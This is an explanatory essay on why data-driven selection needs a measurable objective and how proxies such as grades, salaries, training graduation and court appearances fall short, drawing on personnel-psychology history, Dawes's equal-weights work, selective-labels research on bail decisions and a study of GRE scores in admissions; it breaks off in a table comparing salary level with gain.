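# Why data-driven decisions need a measurable objective, and how proxies such as admissions results and salaries fall short

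## What does a data-driven decision need before it can start?

A data-driven decision uses records of how similar past choices turned out. Lenders choose borrowers this way, and employers and colleges do so in part when they choose staff and students. The decision-maker uses the records to estimate how each option will turn out, ranks the options by that estimate, and chooses the top ones.

Before a decision can be data-driven, someone must define a good outcome and record it across many cases in a comparable form. Often nobody has done this. Parents want a good education for their child and graduates want a worthwhile career, but institutions record grades, salaries and college admissions instead. Decision-makers therefore use these records as proxies, and the quality of their decisions is limited by how closely the proxies match what they care about.

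### The parts of the decision

When a college chooses among applicants, for example, the applicants are its options. For each applicant, the college has some information, X, such as school marks and test scores. For students it admitted in past years, it also has a recorded outcome, Y, such as the average grade at the end of the first year. It uses those past students' data to work out a rule that predicts Y from X, then applies the rule to this year's applicants and admits those with the highest predictions.

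The goal, V, is what the college cares about, whether or not anyone can measure it. Y is a proxy for V, a recorded quantity that the college uses in place of the goal. Once the college sets its procedure to maximize predicted Y, Y also becomes the procedure's objective.

The step from records to rule is ordinary arithmetic. The National Research Council's *Performance Assessment for the Workplace* (1991), a study of how the US military tests its recruits, works through a made-up case with 400 people. Each has a test score of 1 (low), 2 (middle) or 3 (high) and a job performance score from 1 (unacceptable) to 4 (superior). The straight line that best fits the 400 pairs is

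predicted performance = 1.265 + 0.45 × test score,

which gives about 1.72 for a low scorer and 2.62 for a high scorer. The predictions are far from perfect. Of the 100 low scorers, 2 turned out superior, and of the 100 high scorers, 2 turned out unacceptable.

The best-fitting line is the one that minimizes the sum of (Y − predicted Y)² over all 400 people. V does not appear in that sum. If the analyst replaced the performance scores with days of attendance, the same procedure would produce a different line without an error message. Fixed formulas of this kind usually predict a recorded outcome at least as well as experts do, but that is evidence only about predicting Y, not V.

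### Four applicants for two places

Suppose the college has two places left and four applicants. It has used data on its past students to build two rules, one that predicts first-year grades on a four-point scale and one that predicts salary at age 30. All the numbers are invented.

| Applicant | Predicted first-year grade | Predicted salary at 30 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 3.9 | $60,000 |
| Second | 3.7 | $110,000 |
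| Third | 3.4 | $140,000 |
| Fourth | 3.2 | $70,000 |

The college admits the first and second applicants if it ranks by grades, and the second and third if it ranks by salaries. Even if both columns are based on equally good records and equally accurate rules, the first applicant's place depends on which column the college chooses to sort by. More data would make the figures in each column more precise, but it wouldn't determine which column to use. The college could decide by checking which column tracks V more closely, but if it had a complete record of V, it would need neither column.

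One compromise is to score each applicant by predicted salary plus w dollars for every grade point. The second applicant gets in at any positive value of w. The other place goes to either the first applicant, who leads by half a grade point, or the third, who leads by $80,000. They tie when w is $160,000, because half a grade point then adds $80,000. The first applicant gets in if w is higher, and the third if it is lower. The college can compute how much more its past students earned for each extra grade point, but that figure only describes how grades and pay were related. To set w, the college has to decide how much pay it should be willing to give up for better grades.

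### Five choices inside every proxy

The meaning of a simple column name such as "first-year grade" or "salary at 30" depends on the answers to five questions, and changing any one answer can change who gets in.

Someone must also decide whose outcomes count. Both columns in the example concern the applicant alone. A college could also count the benefits to classmates, or to the patients a future doctor will treat. Employment decisions usually count the employer's outcomes, although the worker may have different ideas about what makes a job a success. In *The Criterion Problem*, a review of 75 years of research on measures of job performance, Austin and Villanova (1992) noted growing recognition that such measures involve competing values and more than one point of view.

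The choice people notice is which outcome to record, because the data column is named after it. The outcomes of an education include grades, pay, health, friendships and knowledge of subjects such as chemistry.

The decision also needs a date for measuring the outcome. A first-year grade is available about a year after admission, soon enough to correct next year's rule. A salary at 30 is available perhaps twelve years after admission. It is closer to the career the student wanted, but the college and labour market it reflects may have changed a good deal since. Bechtoldt (1951) pointed out that an outcome at an intermediate stage of selection may also serve as a predictor for a later stage. For example, the first-year grade, which is Y for the admissions office, becomes part of X for an employer.

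A salary also means little without something to compare it with. Suppose that after attending any other college, the third applicant would earn $135,000 at age 30 and the first only $30,000. Admission then adds $5,000 to the third applicant's pay and $30,000 to the first's, so the first gains more from admission even though the third earns far more. The table doesn't show this because it has no figures for what applicants would earn if the college turned them away.

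Lastly, someone has to decide how to combine individual outcomes into an assessment of the whole group. Admitting the applicants with the highest predicted pay maximises the mean pay of those admitted, but the mean is only one way to combine outcomes. Here are three invented groups of five graduates.

| Group | Salaries at 30 (thousands of dollars) | Mean | Median | Share above $60,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
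| A | 40, 45, 50, 55, 310 | 100 | 50 | 20% |
| B | 30, 35, 90, 95, 100 | 70 | 90 | 60% |
| C | 62, 64, 66, 68, 70 | 66 | 66 | 100% |

Group A has the highest mean salary, B has the highest median (the middle salary of the five), and C has the largest share of salaries above $60,000. In a mean, one very high salary can make up for four modest ones. A median doesn't reflect how low the lowest salaries are, and the share above $60,000 counts $62,000 and $310,000 as the same result.

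An analyst who takes a ready-made salary column from a database accepts all five answers, usually from someone who designed the database for another purpose.

### The criterion problem

Personnel psychologists, who study how organisations select and assess workers, ran into this difficulty early. They judge a selection method against a recorded outcome, which they call the criterion, and they call the difficulty of finding a good one the criterion problem. Austin and Villanova begin their history of the problem in 1917, when the United States entered the First World War and a group of psychologists under Robert Yerkes set out to test its recruits. According to the National Research Council, some 1,750,000 men had taken the resulting intelligence test, or a version for those who could not read English, by the end of the war.

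Schools and employers quickly adopted such tests, but employers were soon disappointed. Through the 1920s, employment tests fairly consistently failed to identify the workers who would perform best, and one study found a negative correlation between intelligence scores and success as an executive. A poor result is hard to interpret because the fault may lie in the test or in the measure of success. *Procedures in employment psychology*, a 1926 textbook, warned that a test may predict one sort of accomplishment and not another, and advised checking it against each criterion separately. Investigators who wanted a single figure could weight each criterion by their own judgement of its importance, which is the same problem as deciding how much a grade point is worth.

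During the Second World War, the US Army Air Forces had to train tens of thousands of pilots, and their psychologists built a battery of tests to select them. To check the battery, the Air Forces sent 1,311 applicants into pilot training regardless of their scores. Slightly more than 70 percent failed to finish. The battery predicted very well who would complete training. Every man in the lowest of the nine score bands failed, compared with only 23.9 percent in the highest.

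But the Air Forces wanted pilots who would do well in combat. The Aviation Psychology Program, which ran the testing, used graduation from training as its criterion more than any other administrative decision. This was convenient, but the program also reasoned that pilots needed in combat the skills that training taught, and that a man who failed training would never fly in combat. The program conceded in its report that if training wrongly eliminated men who would have fought well, a test that predicted elimination would repeat the error. In the middle of a war, the psychologists had to accept the existing training.

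Captain John Jenkins and his Navy colleagues tried to get closer to the goal by asking 2,872 experienced combat pilots in the Pacific to name two men they would gladly fly with and two they would not want beside them. In the analysis, published in 1950, none of the tests designed to predict success in training predicted these combat measures to any marked degree. Investigators of the Army's combat records came to the same conclusion.

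The Navy study's finding is limited because pilots' opinions of one another are also a proxy, and the men in the study had already completed training, so the weakest candidates were missing. A test can separate incapable candidates from capable ones and still show almost no relationship to performance among the capable ones. The study does show that striking results on training gave no assurance about combat. Jenkins had already pointed out in 1946 that psychologists wrote hundreds of articles between the wars on building predictors but almost nothing on what the predictors should predict.

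Thousands of later articles on criteria did not solve the problem. Gottfredson (1991), in *The Evaluation of Alternative Measures of Job Performance*, quotes a colleague's remark from 1957: "We don't know what we are doing, but we are doing it very carefully". She explains that psychologists can validate a test against a criterion but generally have nothing to validate the criterion against. Choosing a criterion is ultimately a judgement about how highly the organisation values different kinds of performance.

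### Thorndike's ultimate criterion

Robert Thorndike, who had edited the Aviation Psychology Program's report on its research methods, called the missing standard the "ultimate criterion" in his 1949 book *Personnel Selection*, and the name stuck. He defined it as everything that a given kind of selection or training is finally meant to achieve, which is V in the notation above.

The wartime report had already set out the idea in detail. For a bombardier, the ultimate criterion might be to drop every bomb on the target with maximum precision under combat conditions. The Aviation Psychology Program observed that even this was too simple, because the bombardier also had to fire a gun. A complete ultimate criterion will usually have several parts, and some will be hard to measure. The report ranked immediate criteria, such as passing the first stage of flight training, and intermediate ones,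 such as later gunnery scores, below the ultimate criterion. A commander's rating of a pilot in a combat zone still counted as intermediate, because it recorded the commander's opinion and the Air Forces cared about how the pilot actually flew.

According to the report, people can choose the ultimate criterion only on "rational grounds". They have to argue about the goal until they agree, and for some jobs the authors expected this to take a good deal of soul-searching. Once people agree, data can help to show which of the available records comes closest to that goal.

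### Deficiency and contamination

*The theory and classification of criterion bias* (Brogden and Taylor, 1950) names two ways a proxy can fall short of the ultimate criterion, deficiency and contamination. Deficiency is the part of the goal that the proxy leaves out. If the military judges a mechanic by grades from written training tests that omit the handling of equipment, the grades are deficient. Contamination is the part of the proxy that is unrelated to the goal. In an example from *Criterion Theory and Development*, a teaching guide from the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology, a supervisor learns that an employee got a top score on a reasoning test and then rates that employee's decisions at work. Knowing the score influences the rating, so the test appears to predict good decisions.

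A little algebra shows when these faults do harm. Suppose, as a simplification, that the parts add up:

V = S + D and Y = S + C + e,

where S is what the goal and the proxy share, D is the deficiency, C is the contamination and e is random error. The information X then relates to each of them as follows, with "cov" for covariance, a measure of how far two quantities rise and fall together:

cov(X, Y) = cov(X, S) + cov(X, C)
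cov(X, V) = cov(X, S) + cov(X, D).

The analyst sees only the first line. Contamination misleads when X is related to C, and deficiency misleads when X is related to D. The National Research Council reached the same conclusion in words. In the extreme case, X is related only to C. The Aviation Psychology Program's example was a vocabulary test that predicts gunnery school grades quite well, because the school sets written work, but is useless for finding good gunners.

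Unlike contamination, random error weakens every relationship with Y without creating false ones, and an analyst can make up for it by collecting more cases. The program found severe random error in bombing practice, even in the distance by which bombs missed the target, which seems a highly relevant measure of a bombardier. When the psychologists compared each man's results on different missions, the median correlation was only .08, partly because the miss depended on the pilot as much as on the bombardier. But collecting more cases does not reduce contamination. With a larger sample, the vocabulary test would predict gunnery-school grades more precisely but would be no better at finding gunners. Contamination can also grow once the proxy is in use, if people who are rewarded for the measure find ways to raise it without serving the goal. This is one way to produce the effect economists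 call Goodhart's law.

Deficiency is usually the harder fault to find. An analyst who suspects that supervisors favour good-looking employees can collect photographs and check. But deficiency includes the parts of good performance that nobody thought of when drawing up the measure, as Brown points out in the textbook chapter *Evaluating Criterion*, and the file has no column for those parts.

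## Does the objective really have to be measurable?

A college needs a recorded outcome to fit a rule to past cases, even though every record leaves out part of the goal. If it ignores the records for that reason and lets experienced people choose the students they think best, it will struggle to find out whether they choose well. The main exception is a simple kind of rule that works without fitting, provided someone knows which factors matter and in which direction.

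### Fitting, comparing and learning

Comparing two ways of choosing requires a record of outcomes, just as fitting a rule to data does. If one admissions officer trusts test scores and another trusts essays, each can point to excellent students they admitted. To find out who chooses better, the college has to score both officers' choices on the same outcome.

Learning from mistakes is harder still without a record, because unrecorded judgement tends to look better than it is. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), the psychologist Robyn Dawes gave the example of admissions officers who feel vindicated when a candidate they favoured does well, although the programme may have produced much of the success. Similarly, a waiter who expects a poor tip may give worse service and then get one. Dawes advised clinicians to write down predictions about their patients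 in advance, so that they would remember the failures as easily as the successes. This only helps if they later record something to check the predictions against.

### A utility function is not a measuring instrument

Decision theory seems to offer a way out. In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone with consistent preferences acts as if maximising a number, called utility. Their theorem concerns preferences over gambles and is now usually stated with four conditions:

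- Completeness: for any two gambles, the person prefers one or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: someone who prefers A to B still prefers A when each is mixed, at the same odds, with the same third option.

If a person's preferences meet all four, there is a function u such that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility,

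p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + …,

where each p is the probability of an outcome x. The zero point and the unit of u are arbitrary, as they are for temperature.

Suppose a graduate prefers research to teaching and teaching to sales. Let u(research) = 1 and u(sales) = 0. To find u(teaching), we ask her what chance of research, with sales otherwise, would be just as good as teaching for certain. If she answers 70 percent, u(teaching) = 0.7. The number comes entirely from her answer, so if she has no idea how much she would like teaching, the theorem doesn't help her find out.

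To use utility as its recorded outcome, a college would need a figure like this for each past student, based on how their education turned out. It would also have to decide whose preferences to use. Its admissions committee may not have a utility function, since majorities of its members can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The theorem shows that a consistent person has an objective, but someone still has to measure it.

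### Experts against formulas

Psychologists have often compared people's predictions with those of formulas. In mechanical prediction, a fixed rule combines the information, while in clinical prediction a person looks over the same information and forms a judgement. The researcher then checks both predictions against what happened.

Paul Meehl reviewed the early comparisons of formulas with clinicians in his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* and found that the formulas did better. By 1965, according to Dawes, Meehl knew of only one study in which the clinicians had done better, and another psychologist soon disputed it. Grove and Meehl drew on 136 studies in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (1996) and found the mechanical method equal or superior almost every time. Grove, Zald and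 colleagues estimated in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000) that mechanical prediction was about 10 percent more accurate on average, across studies of health and behaviour. It was substantially more accurate in 33 to 47 percent of the studies, depending on the analysis. In the rest it had no large advantage, but a formula that only matches an expert is usually cheaper to run.

One of Dawes's own studies, from 1971, examined graduate admissions in psychology at the University of Oregon. In 1969 the faculty rated 111 students who had entered between 1964 and 1967, from 1 (dropped out in academic difficulty) to 5 (outstanding). Dawes fitted a formula to predict these ratings from a student's score on the Graduate Record Examination (GRE), the undergraduate grade average and the selectivity of the undergraduate college. For students he had not used to fit the formula, its predictions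 correlated .38 with the faculty ratings, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. The admissions committee's original ratings correlated only .19.

The committee's figure comes from only 23 students, because the committee had changed its rating scale from year to year. With so few, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −.24 to .56, so this study alone can't show that the committee was worse. Its result matters mainly because so many other studies have found similar results.

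Dawes thought the formulas did better because people are good at deciding what information to look for and poor at combining it. In a study by Hillel Einhorn, expert doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, coded what they saw and rated the overall severity. The overall ratings had almost no relationship to how long the patients survived, but a formula that combined the coded features did predict survival.

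Survival is close to what doctors and patients care about, but in most of these contests the researchers scored both sides only on recorded grades, diagnoses or ratings. An Oregon committee member might have favoured an applicant who would bring a neglected subject into the department. If the faculty later gave that student an average rating, the choice counted as an error. Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Ground(less) Truth*, argue that this mismatch is common in studies of people and algorithms. The people are often judging something nobody has recorded, such as a patient's disease status, while the algorithm predicts whatever label is in the data.

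Dawes had heard a version of this objection and admitted that his outcomes were "short-term and unprofound". He replied that the distant future is harder for everyone to predict, and that nobody had explained why formulas' predictions should worsen faster than people's. Critics had also failed to produce a counterexample in 25 years. This is a good answer to someone who wants the same kind of outcome measured later, but a weaker one to someone who says the record omits part of the goal, because a counterexample would need a record of the omitted part.

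### Selective labels

More recently, *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) compared judges in New York City with a machine-learning algorithm. After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. The researchers had more than 500,000 cases from 2008 to 2013, according to the Bureau of Justice Assistance's digest of the study's 2017 version. They trained the algorithm on case information available to the judges to predict which defendants would fail to appear in court.

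In one simulation, the algorithm jailed as many people as the judges had but selected them by predicted risk, and failures to appear in court fell by 24.7 percent. In another, it jailed 41.9 percent fewer people with no rise in failures to appear.

These figures partly depend on how jailed defendants would have behaved if judges had released them, which nobody observed. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) calls such data selectively labelled, because past decisions determined which outcomes anyone could observe.

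In a hypothetical case, a hundred defendants have identical files. Sixty seem calm in court, and 10 percent of them would fail to appear if released. Forty seem agitated, and 50 percent of them would fail to appear. The judge notices the difference and releases only the calm ones. The records then include outcomes only for the calm defendants, so an algorithm trained on those records assigns a 10 percent risk to all hundred. If the court releases everyone on that advice, 26 fail to appear instead of the predicted 10.

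Colleges have the same problem, since they see college grades only for the students they admitted. Dawes also pointed out that when a college admits students with weak test scores, it is usually because their previous grades were strong, and vice versa. Among admitted students, high scores therefore tend to go with lower previous grades, which can make each look less useful than it would among all applicants. The wartime Army Air Forces avoided these problems by ignoring test scores for one group of trainee pilots, but a court could not reasonably release every defendant to improve its data.

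De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova explain in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* that standard statistical corrections often fail even when the file contains everything the judge knew. If judges always jail a certain kind of defendant, there are no released defendants of that kind to learn from.

Kleinberg and colleagues relied on the court assigning cases to judges more or less at random, so strict and lenient judges saw similar defendants. Suppose two judges each get 1,000 cases. The lenient judge releases 900 people. The strict judge releases 800, and 72 of them fail to appear. An analyst can take the lenient judge's 900, use the algorithm to choose the 100 with the highest predicted risk to jail, and count how many of the remaining 800 failed to appear. If 60 did, the algorithm has done better than the strict judge while jailing the same number.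 The analyst knows all 800 outcomes because the lenient judge released all 900 people.

The comparison assumes that the lenient judge is no better than the strict one at spotting risks the file doesn't show. It also provides no outcomes for people whom even lenient judges jail. Some of the study's evidence avoids these problems. Judges released about half of the defendants the algorithm placed in the riskiest 1 percent. According to the Bureau of Justice Assistance, that group failed to appear at 3.6 times the rate for all defendants. Judges who were good at predicting failure to appear would have released fewer of these defendants, unless they had other reasons for releasing them.

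Statisticians are still working on the problem of selective labels. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) welcomed new methods for evaluating algorithms on data with selective labels. The developers of these methods had tried them in a criminal justice setting.

### Omitted payoffs

The judges may also have cared about things other than court appearances. A judge might jail someone who is likely to appear in court but might hurt somebody first, or release a riskier defendant who has children at home. Economists call these considerations omitted payoffs, because the decision-maker cares about them but the recorded outcome doesn't include them. Psychologists call a proxy that leaves them out deficient.

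Kleinberg and colleagues dealt with this by checking other outcomes they could measure. Choosing whom to jail by the algorithm's predictions reduced every category of crime they examined, including violent crime. They also required that Black and Hispanic defendants make up no larger a share of those jailed than of all defendants. Under that rule, failures to appear still fell by 23.0 percent, compared with 24.7 percent without it. If the judges were accepting more missed court appearances for the sake of less violence or more racial balance, the algorithm could have served those aims with fewer missed appearances.

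These checks work only for payoffs that someone has recorded. The researchers could count arrests for violent crime because the police recorded them, but they couldn't check in the same way whether judges had spared families the loss of a parent's wages.

UChicago Crime Lab (2024) returned to the New York data with a method by the economist Ashesh Rambachan that doesn't require the analyst to know what judges want. The analyst supposes that each judge predicts risk accurately, perhaps using information missing from the file, and maximises their own utility function, then checks whether any such function could explain the judge's decisions. The analyst has to restrict which characteristics a judge's preferences may depend on, since otherwise some set of preferences could explain almost anything. Courthouse News, in *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*, reported Rambachan's estimate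 from 758,027 decisions that at least 20 percent of judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. Rambachan also stressed that replacing judges with an algorithm would not necessarily be an improvement, because that depends on what the justice system is trying to achieve. His method can show that no permitted goal explains a judge's decisions, but it can't determine which goal the judge ought to have.

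### Rules without a fitted outcome

Dawes considered a graduate school that wants students who will eventually achieve "professional self-actualization". Nobody has defined this precisely, and even with a definition, the school would have to wait at least 20 years after its students finished to measure it. But the school may be fairly confident that it is associated with intelligence, past accomplishment and, Dawes added half-jokingly, a talent for impressing colleagues. GRE scores, undergraduate grades and letters of recommendation, which are already in the application, are rough indicators of these three traits. Dawes suggested simply adding them up.

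The numbers need to be on a common scale before they are added. Dawes described two applicants, one with a GRE score of 750 and a grade average of 3.3, the other with 680 and 3.7. Adding the raw numbers gives 753.3 and 683.7, so the grades barely affect the totals. If applicants average 650 on the GRE with a standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) of 100, and 3.5 in grades with a standard deviation of 0.25, the scores can be measured in standard deviations instead. The first applicant then gets 1.0 − 0.8 = 0.2 and the second 0.3 + 0.8 = 1.1, so the second ranks higher. Using equal weights is still a decision about how much of one measure to trade for the other, and here it makes 100 GRE points worth a quarter of a grade point.

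A second approach is to model the expert who judges applicants. An analyst fits a formula that predicts the expert's past ratings from the applicants' files, then uses it in place of the expert. Henry Wallace, later US Vice President, suggested a similar method in 1923 for working out what corn judges based their ratings on. This approach requires a record of the expert's ratings but not of how the applicants turned out. The formula can do better than the expert because it always gives the same file the same score, while the expert's ratings vary from day to day. However, it will also copy any consistent prejudice in those ratings.

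Dawes compared these methods on several tasks. In the first task below, 29 clinical psychologists judged from personality tests whether each of 861 patients was neurotic or psychotic. In the next two, graduate students at Illinois and Oregon predicted the first-year grades of 90 Illinois graduate students from ten measures. The last task is the Oregon admissions study. The figures are correlations with the recorded outcome.

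| Task | Judges | Model of the judge | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, tested on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychiatric diagnosis | .28 | .31 | .30 | .34 | .46 |
| Grades, Illinois judges | .33 | .50 | .51 | .60 | .57 |
| Grades, Oregon judges | .37 | .43 | .51 | .60 | .57 |
| Faculty ratings | .19 | .25 | .39 | .48 | .38 |

The models beat the judges every time. But Dawes and his colleague Bernard Corrigan also generated 10,000 randomly weighted formulas for each task, fixing only whether each factor counted for or against. On average, these formulas did about as well as the models of the judges, or better. So the judges' weights seem to have added little beyond the direction of each factor.

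Equal weights did better still, and in three of the four rows they beat weights fitted to the outcome. Fitted weights are unreliable in small samples. By Dawes's rule of thumb, an analyst needs 15 or 20 cases per factor before fitting is worth the trouble. The Illinois studies had nine students per measure. The psychiatric study had 78 patients per test score, and there fitted weights clearly did better.

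### Why rough weights are enough

Suppose two standardised factors, X₁ and X₂, are unrelated to each other, and the best possible linear rule is 2X₁ + X₂. Let R be that rule's correlation with the outcome. For any other weights,

correlation with the outcome = R × correlation with the best rule's predictions.

This holds because the best linear rule's errors are uncorrelated with both factors, so no other weighting of those factors can predict the errors. An imperfect rule therefore loses accuracy only to the extent that its predictions differ from the best rule's.

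| Rule used | Share of R it keeps |
|---|---|
| X₁ + X₂ (equal weights) | 95% |
| X₁ + 2X₂ (weights swapped) | 80% |
| X₂ alone (main factor left out) | 45% |
| X₁ − X₂ (one direction wrong) | 32% |

Equal weights lose only 5 percent of the best rule's accuracy when one factor deserves twice the weight of the other. If the two factors have a correlation of .5, the loss falls to about 2 percent. Dawes called this a "flat maximum", meaning that changing the weights makes little difference near the best ones. Accuracy falls much further if the rule leaves out an important factor, gets a factor's direction wrong or includes many that don't matter. If only one of ten uncorrelated factors matters, adding up all ten keeps just 32 percent of the best rule's accuracy.

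The same reasoning has influenced algorithms that do use a recorded outcome. *Psychological AI* describes a method for predicting failure to appear in court. The method selects a few factors, fits their weights and then rounds them, giving up precision to predict better.

Equal weights have also settled a real dispute in which there was no recorded outcome to fit a model to. In 1974 the Denver police wanted a new type of bullet, and civil liberties groups objected that it would cause worse injuries. Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman asked the policymakers what mattered to them, and arrived at stopping power, the risk of serious injury and the risk to bystanders. Ballistics experts rated each bullet on all three. The policymakers couldn't agree on weights, so the researchers weighted the three equally and found a bullet that stopped people more effectively than the existing bullet and was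 less likely to injure them seriously. The city council accepted it. Dawes reported no later count of injuries, so the evidence for the choice is the experts' ratings.

The general evidence for equal weights comes from recorded outcomes. Dawes could recommend equal weights for an unmeasurable goal because they had already predicted grades, diagnoses and faculty ratings. Some of the recorded outcomes were quite subjective. In one study, 27 people rated the happiness of their relationships on a seven-point scale, and the rate of lovemaking minus the rate of arguments correlated .40 with their ratings. People can therefore check a rule against subjective ratings, not just sums of money or counts.

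Professional self-actualization doesn't even have a rating to check. Suppose the school is wrong about letters of recommendation, and the students who most impress their teachers tend to end up in careers they dislike. In a study of grades, a similar mistake would show up as a lower correlation. Here, the school would have no way to notice it and could go on favouring the wrong applicants for decades.

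## What should a college admissions office try to maximise?

An admissions office with a fixed number of places could give them to the applicants who would get the best first-year grades, or to those most likely to graduate, earn a lot or reach positions of influence. It could also favour the applicants who would gain most from attending, or try to assemble a class whose members can teach one another a lot. Ranking four applicants by salary instead of grades changed who got in, and each of the other aims could change the list again. The office also can't measure a student's gain directly, because nobody can both attend a college and go somewhere else instead.

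Some offices have avoided choosing what to maximise by treating their own past decisions as the outcome. *Algorithms for College Admissions Decision Support* (Lee, Harvey and colleagues, 2024) describes software that ranks applicants for human reviewers, typically by their predicted chance of admission. The University of Texas at Austin used such a program, GRADE, for graduate applications. Reviewers quickly checked applicants with very high or very low scores and spent most of their time on the rest. The university abandoned GRADE in 2020, after critics objected that it could reinforce past bias and that it relied on how elite an applicant's undergraduate college was. Such software copies past preferences, including any the office might not want to defend. To improve on its past decisions, an office needs an outcome measured after admission.

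### Grades and graduation

Grades are the earliest of these outcomes. Their main weakness is that students choose many of their courses, so two students with the same average may not have done equally well if one took easier courses. An office can reduce the problem by counting only courses that every student has to take.

Graduation is closer than average grades to what students and parents want from a college, but it does little to distinguish between students where nearly everyone graduates. An office that mainly wants students who can cope with the work may still prefer a threshold to an average. It can look for applicants likely to reach a set standard and choose among them on other grounds, such as public service. An office that maximises average grades has to prefer a likely A student to a likely A− student, even if both would manage comfortably.

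### Test scores at a policy school

Even when an office has decided to maximise grades, predicting them better may not improve its choices much. In *Reassessing the Role of Standardized Tests in University Admissions*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) studied a two-year master's programme in public policy at a competitive American professional school. They used 13,092 applications from nine admissions rounds between 2013–14 and 2023–24, leaving out two rounds in which test scores were optional. Of the applicants, 2,159 enrolled.

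Their main outcome was a student's average grade in the first-semester economics and statistics courses. The programme requires both courses and wants to be sure that admitted students can handle them. The grading curve also stayed much the same over the decade, so grades from different years are comparable. Some grades were missing because about 10 percent of students were exempt from statistics and 20 percent from economics, usually in subjects they already knew well. For students with only one of the two grades, the researchers used that grade.

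Only about one in six applicants enrolled, so the rest had no grades. This is the problem of selective labels again, and the researchers dealt with it by filling in the missing grades with estimates, which is called imputation. They trained a model on the enrolled students to estimate the chance of each grade, from A down to B− or lower, using everything in an application. They then drew each missing grade at random according to those chances, and did this 200 times. An applicant with a 30 percent chance of an A in statistics would get one in about 60 of the 200 rounds. The variation in the final result across rounds measures how much uncertainty the filled-in grades add.

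Imputation works only if applicants who never enrolled would have done about as well as enrolled students with similar files. As some evidence for this, the researchers found that a model using the files could tell a random admitted applicant from a random rejected one about 89 percent of the time, so admissions staff seem to have acted on little that was missing from the files. That check doesn't cover applicants who were admitted but went elsewhere, who may have differed in ways that other colleges noticed. The researchers also got similar results when they repeated the analysis using only enrolled students, and again using only the half of applicants with at least a 10 percent chance of enrolling.

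They then compared predictions made with and without GRE scores, measuring accuracy by R², the share of the variation in grades that the predictions account for. With undergraduate grades alone, R² was 8 percent, and adding GRE scores raised it to 31 percent. Part of the reason is that the same undergraduate grade means different things at different colleges. Once the researchers accounted for the strength of each applicant's college, R² was 18 percent without the GRE and 35 percent with it.

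To see how useful this was to an admissions office, they ranked the applicants by predicted grade and admitted the top 20 percent under each model.

| Information besides the GRE | R² without GRE | R² with GRE | Class's average grade without GRE | Class's average grade with GRE | Decisions that differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past grades and strength of college | 0.18 | 0.35 | 3.58 | 3.63 | 13.4% |
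| The same, plus details from the whole file | 0.24 | 0.35 | 3.62 | 3.64 | 9.5% |

Test scores nearly doubled R² but raised the class's average by only 0.05 grade points. The second row adds details that the researchers used language models to extract from transcripts, letters of recommendation, résumés and essays, such as whether an applicant had taken microeconomics and how well they did. With these details, the gain from test scores fell to about 0.03.

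### Why better predictions change so little

An admissions office only has to decide whether each applicant is above or below a cutoff. Suppose the cutoff is a predicted grade of 3.5. If test scores move one applicant's prediction from 3.7 to 3.9 and another's from 3.0 to 3.2, both predictions may be more accurate, but the first applicant still gets in and the second still doesn't. New information changes a decision only when it moves an applicant's prediction across the cutoff, and most of the applicants this happens to were already close to it.

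Suppose 1,000 applicants compete for 200 places. In the first row of the table, the two policies disagree about 134 applicants, 67 of whom get in only with test scores and 67 only without them. Gaebler and colleagues are right that most decisions stay the same, but about a third of the admitted class changes, which matters a good deal to those applicants. The class's average rises by only 0.051 because each newcomer does, on average, about 0.15 of a grade point better than the person they replace, which is less than half the usual gap between a B+ and an A−.

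The researchers also give a formula for the gain. If grades and predictions follow bell-shaped (jointly normal) distributions,

gain in the class's average grade = σ × (ρ₁ − ρ₀) × k.

Here σ is the standard deviation of grades among all applicants, and ρ₁ and ρ₀ are the correlations between predicted and actual grades with and without test scores. The last factor, k, depends on the share of applicants the college admits.

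Each part of the formula helps explain the small result. R² is the square of the correlation, so when R² rises from 0.18 to 0.35, the correlation rises only from about 0.43 to 0.59. Most students in these courses get a B+ or an A−, which keeps σ small. For a programme that admits 20 percent of applicants, k is about 1.4. At a college that admits 5 percent, k is about 2.1, so the same improvement in prediction would produce a gain about 50 percent larger.

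The most selective undergraduate colleges might therefore get more from test scores than this programme did. They might also find it harder to do without them, because so many of their applicants have near-perfect school grades. The researchers' policies without test scores also depended on software that could read whole transcripts, so staff without it might choose a weaker class if they lost the scores. The study is good evidence that a large rise in R² can have a small effect on who does well in the class, but weaker evidence that a selective undergraduate college could drop its tests.

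### Adding leadership and service

The programme cares about grades in economics and statistics, but it also wants people who are likely to lead and to work in government or the public interest. Gaebler and colleagues therefore tried a second objective, based on the programme's scoring guide, which covers academics, leadership, service and receptiveness. They used predicted grades for the academic part and estimated the other three from formulas fitted to expert readers' ratings in a recent round. They then combined the four, using the programme's weights, into a score out of 20.

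When the researchers admitted the applicants with the highest totals, the class averaged 15.7 with test scores and 15.5 without, a gap of about 0.06 standard deviations, compared with 0.09 when only grades counted. The smaller gap makes sense because a GRE score carries little information about someone's commitment to public service.

The applicants whom the programme actually admitted averaged only 14.9, even though staff had seen their GRE scores. So replacing staff decisions with a formula made more difference than adding test scores to the formula. But the comparison favours the formula. Its ratings for leadership, service and receptiveness are estimates of what readers would have written, and the researchers used them both to choose the simulated class and to score the real one. As in Dawes's Oregon study, staff got no credit for choosing applicants with qualities that the measure missed.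 No one checked, either, whether applicants with high ratings for service went on to serve the public.

### Level and gain

The applicants who will do best are not always the ones who gain most from the college. Suppose a college has one place left for two applicants, with these invented salaries at age 30.

| Applicant | Salary with the college | Salary without it | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $120,000 | $118,000 | $2,000 |
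| Second | $70,000 | $45,000 | $25,000 |

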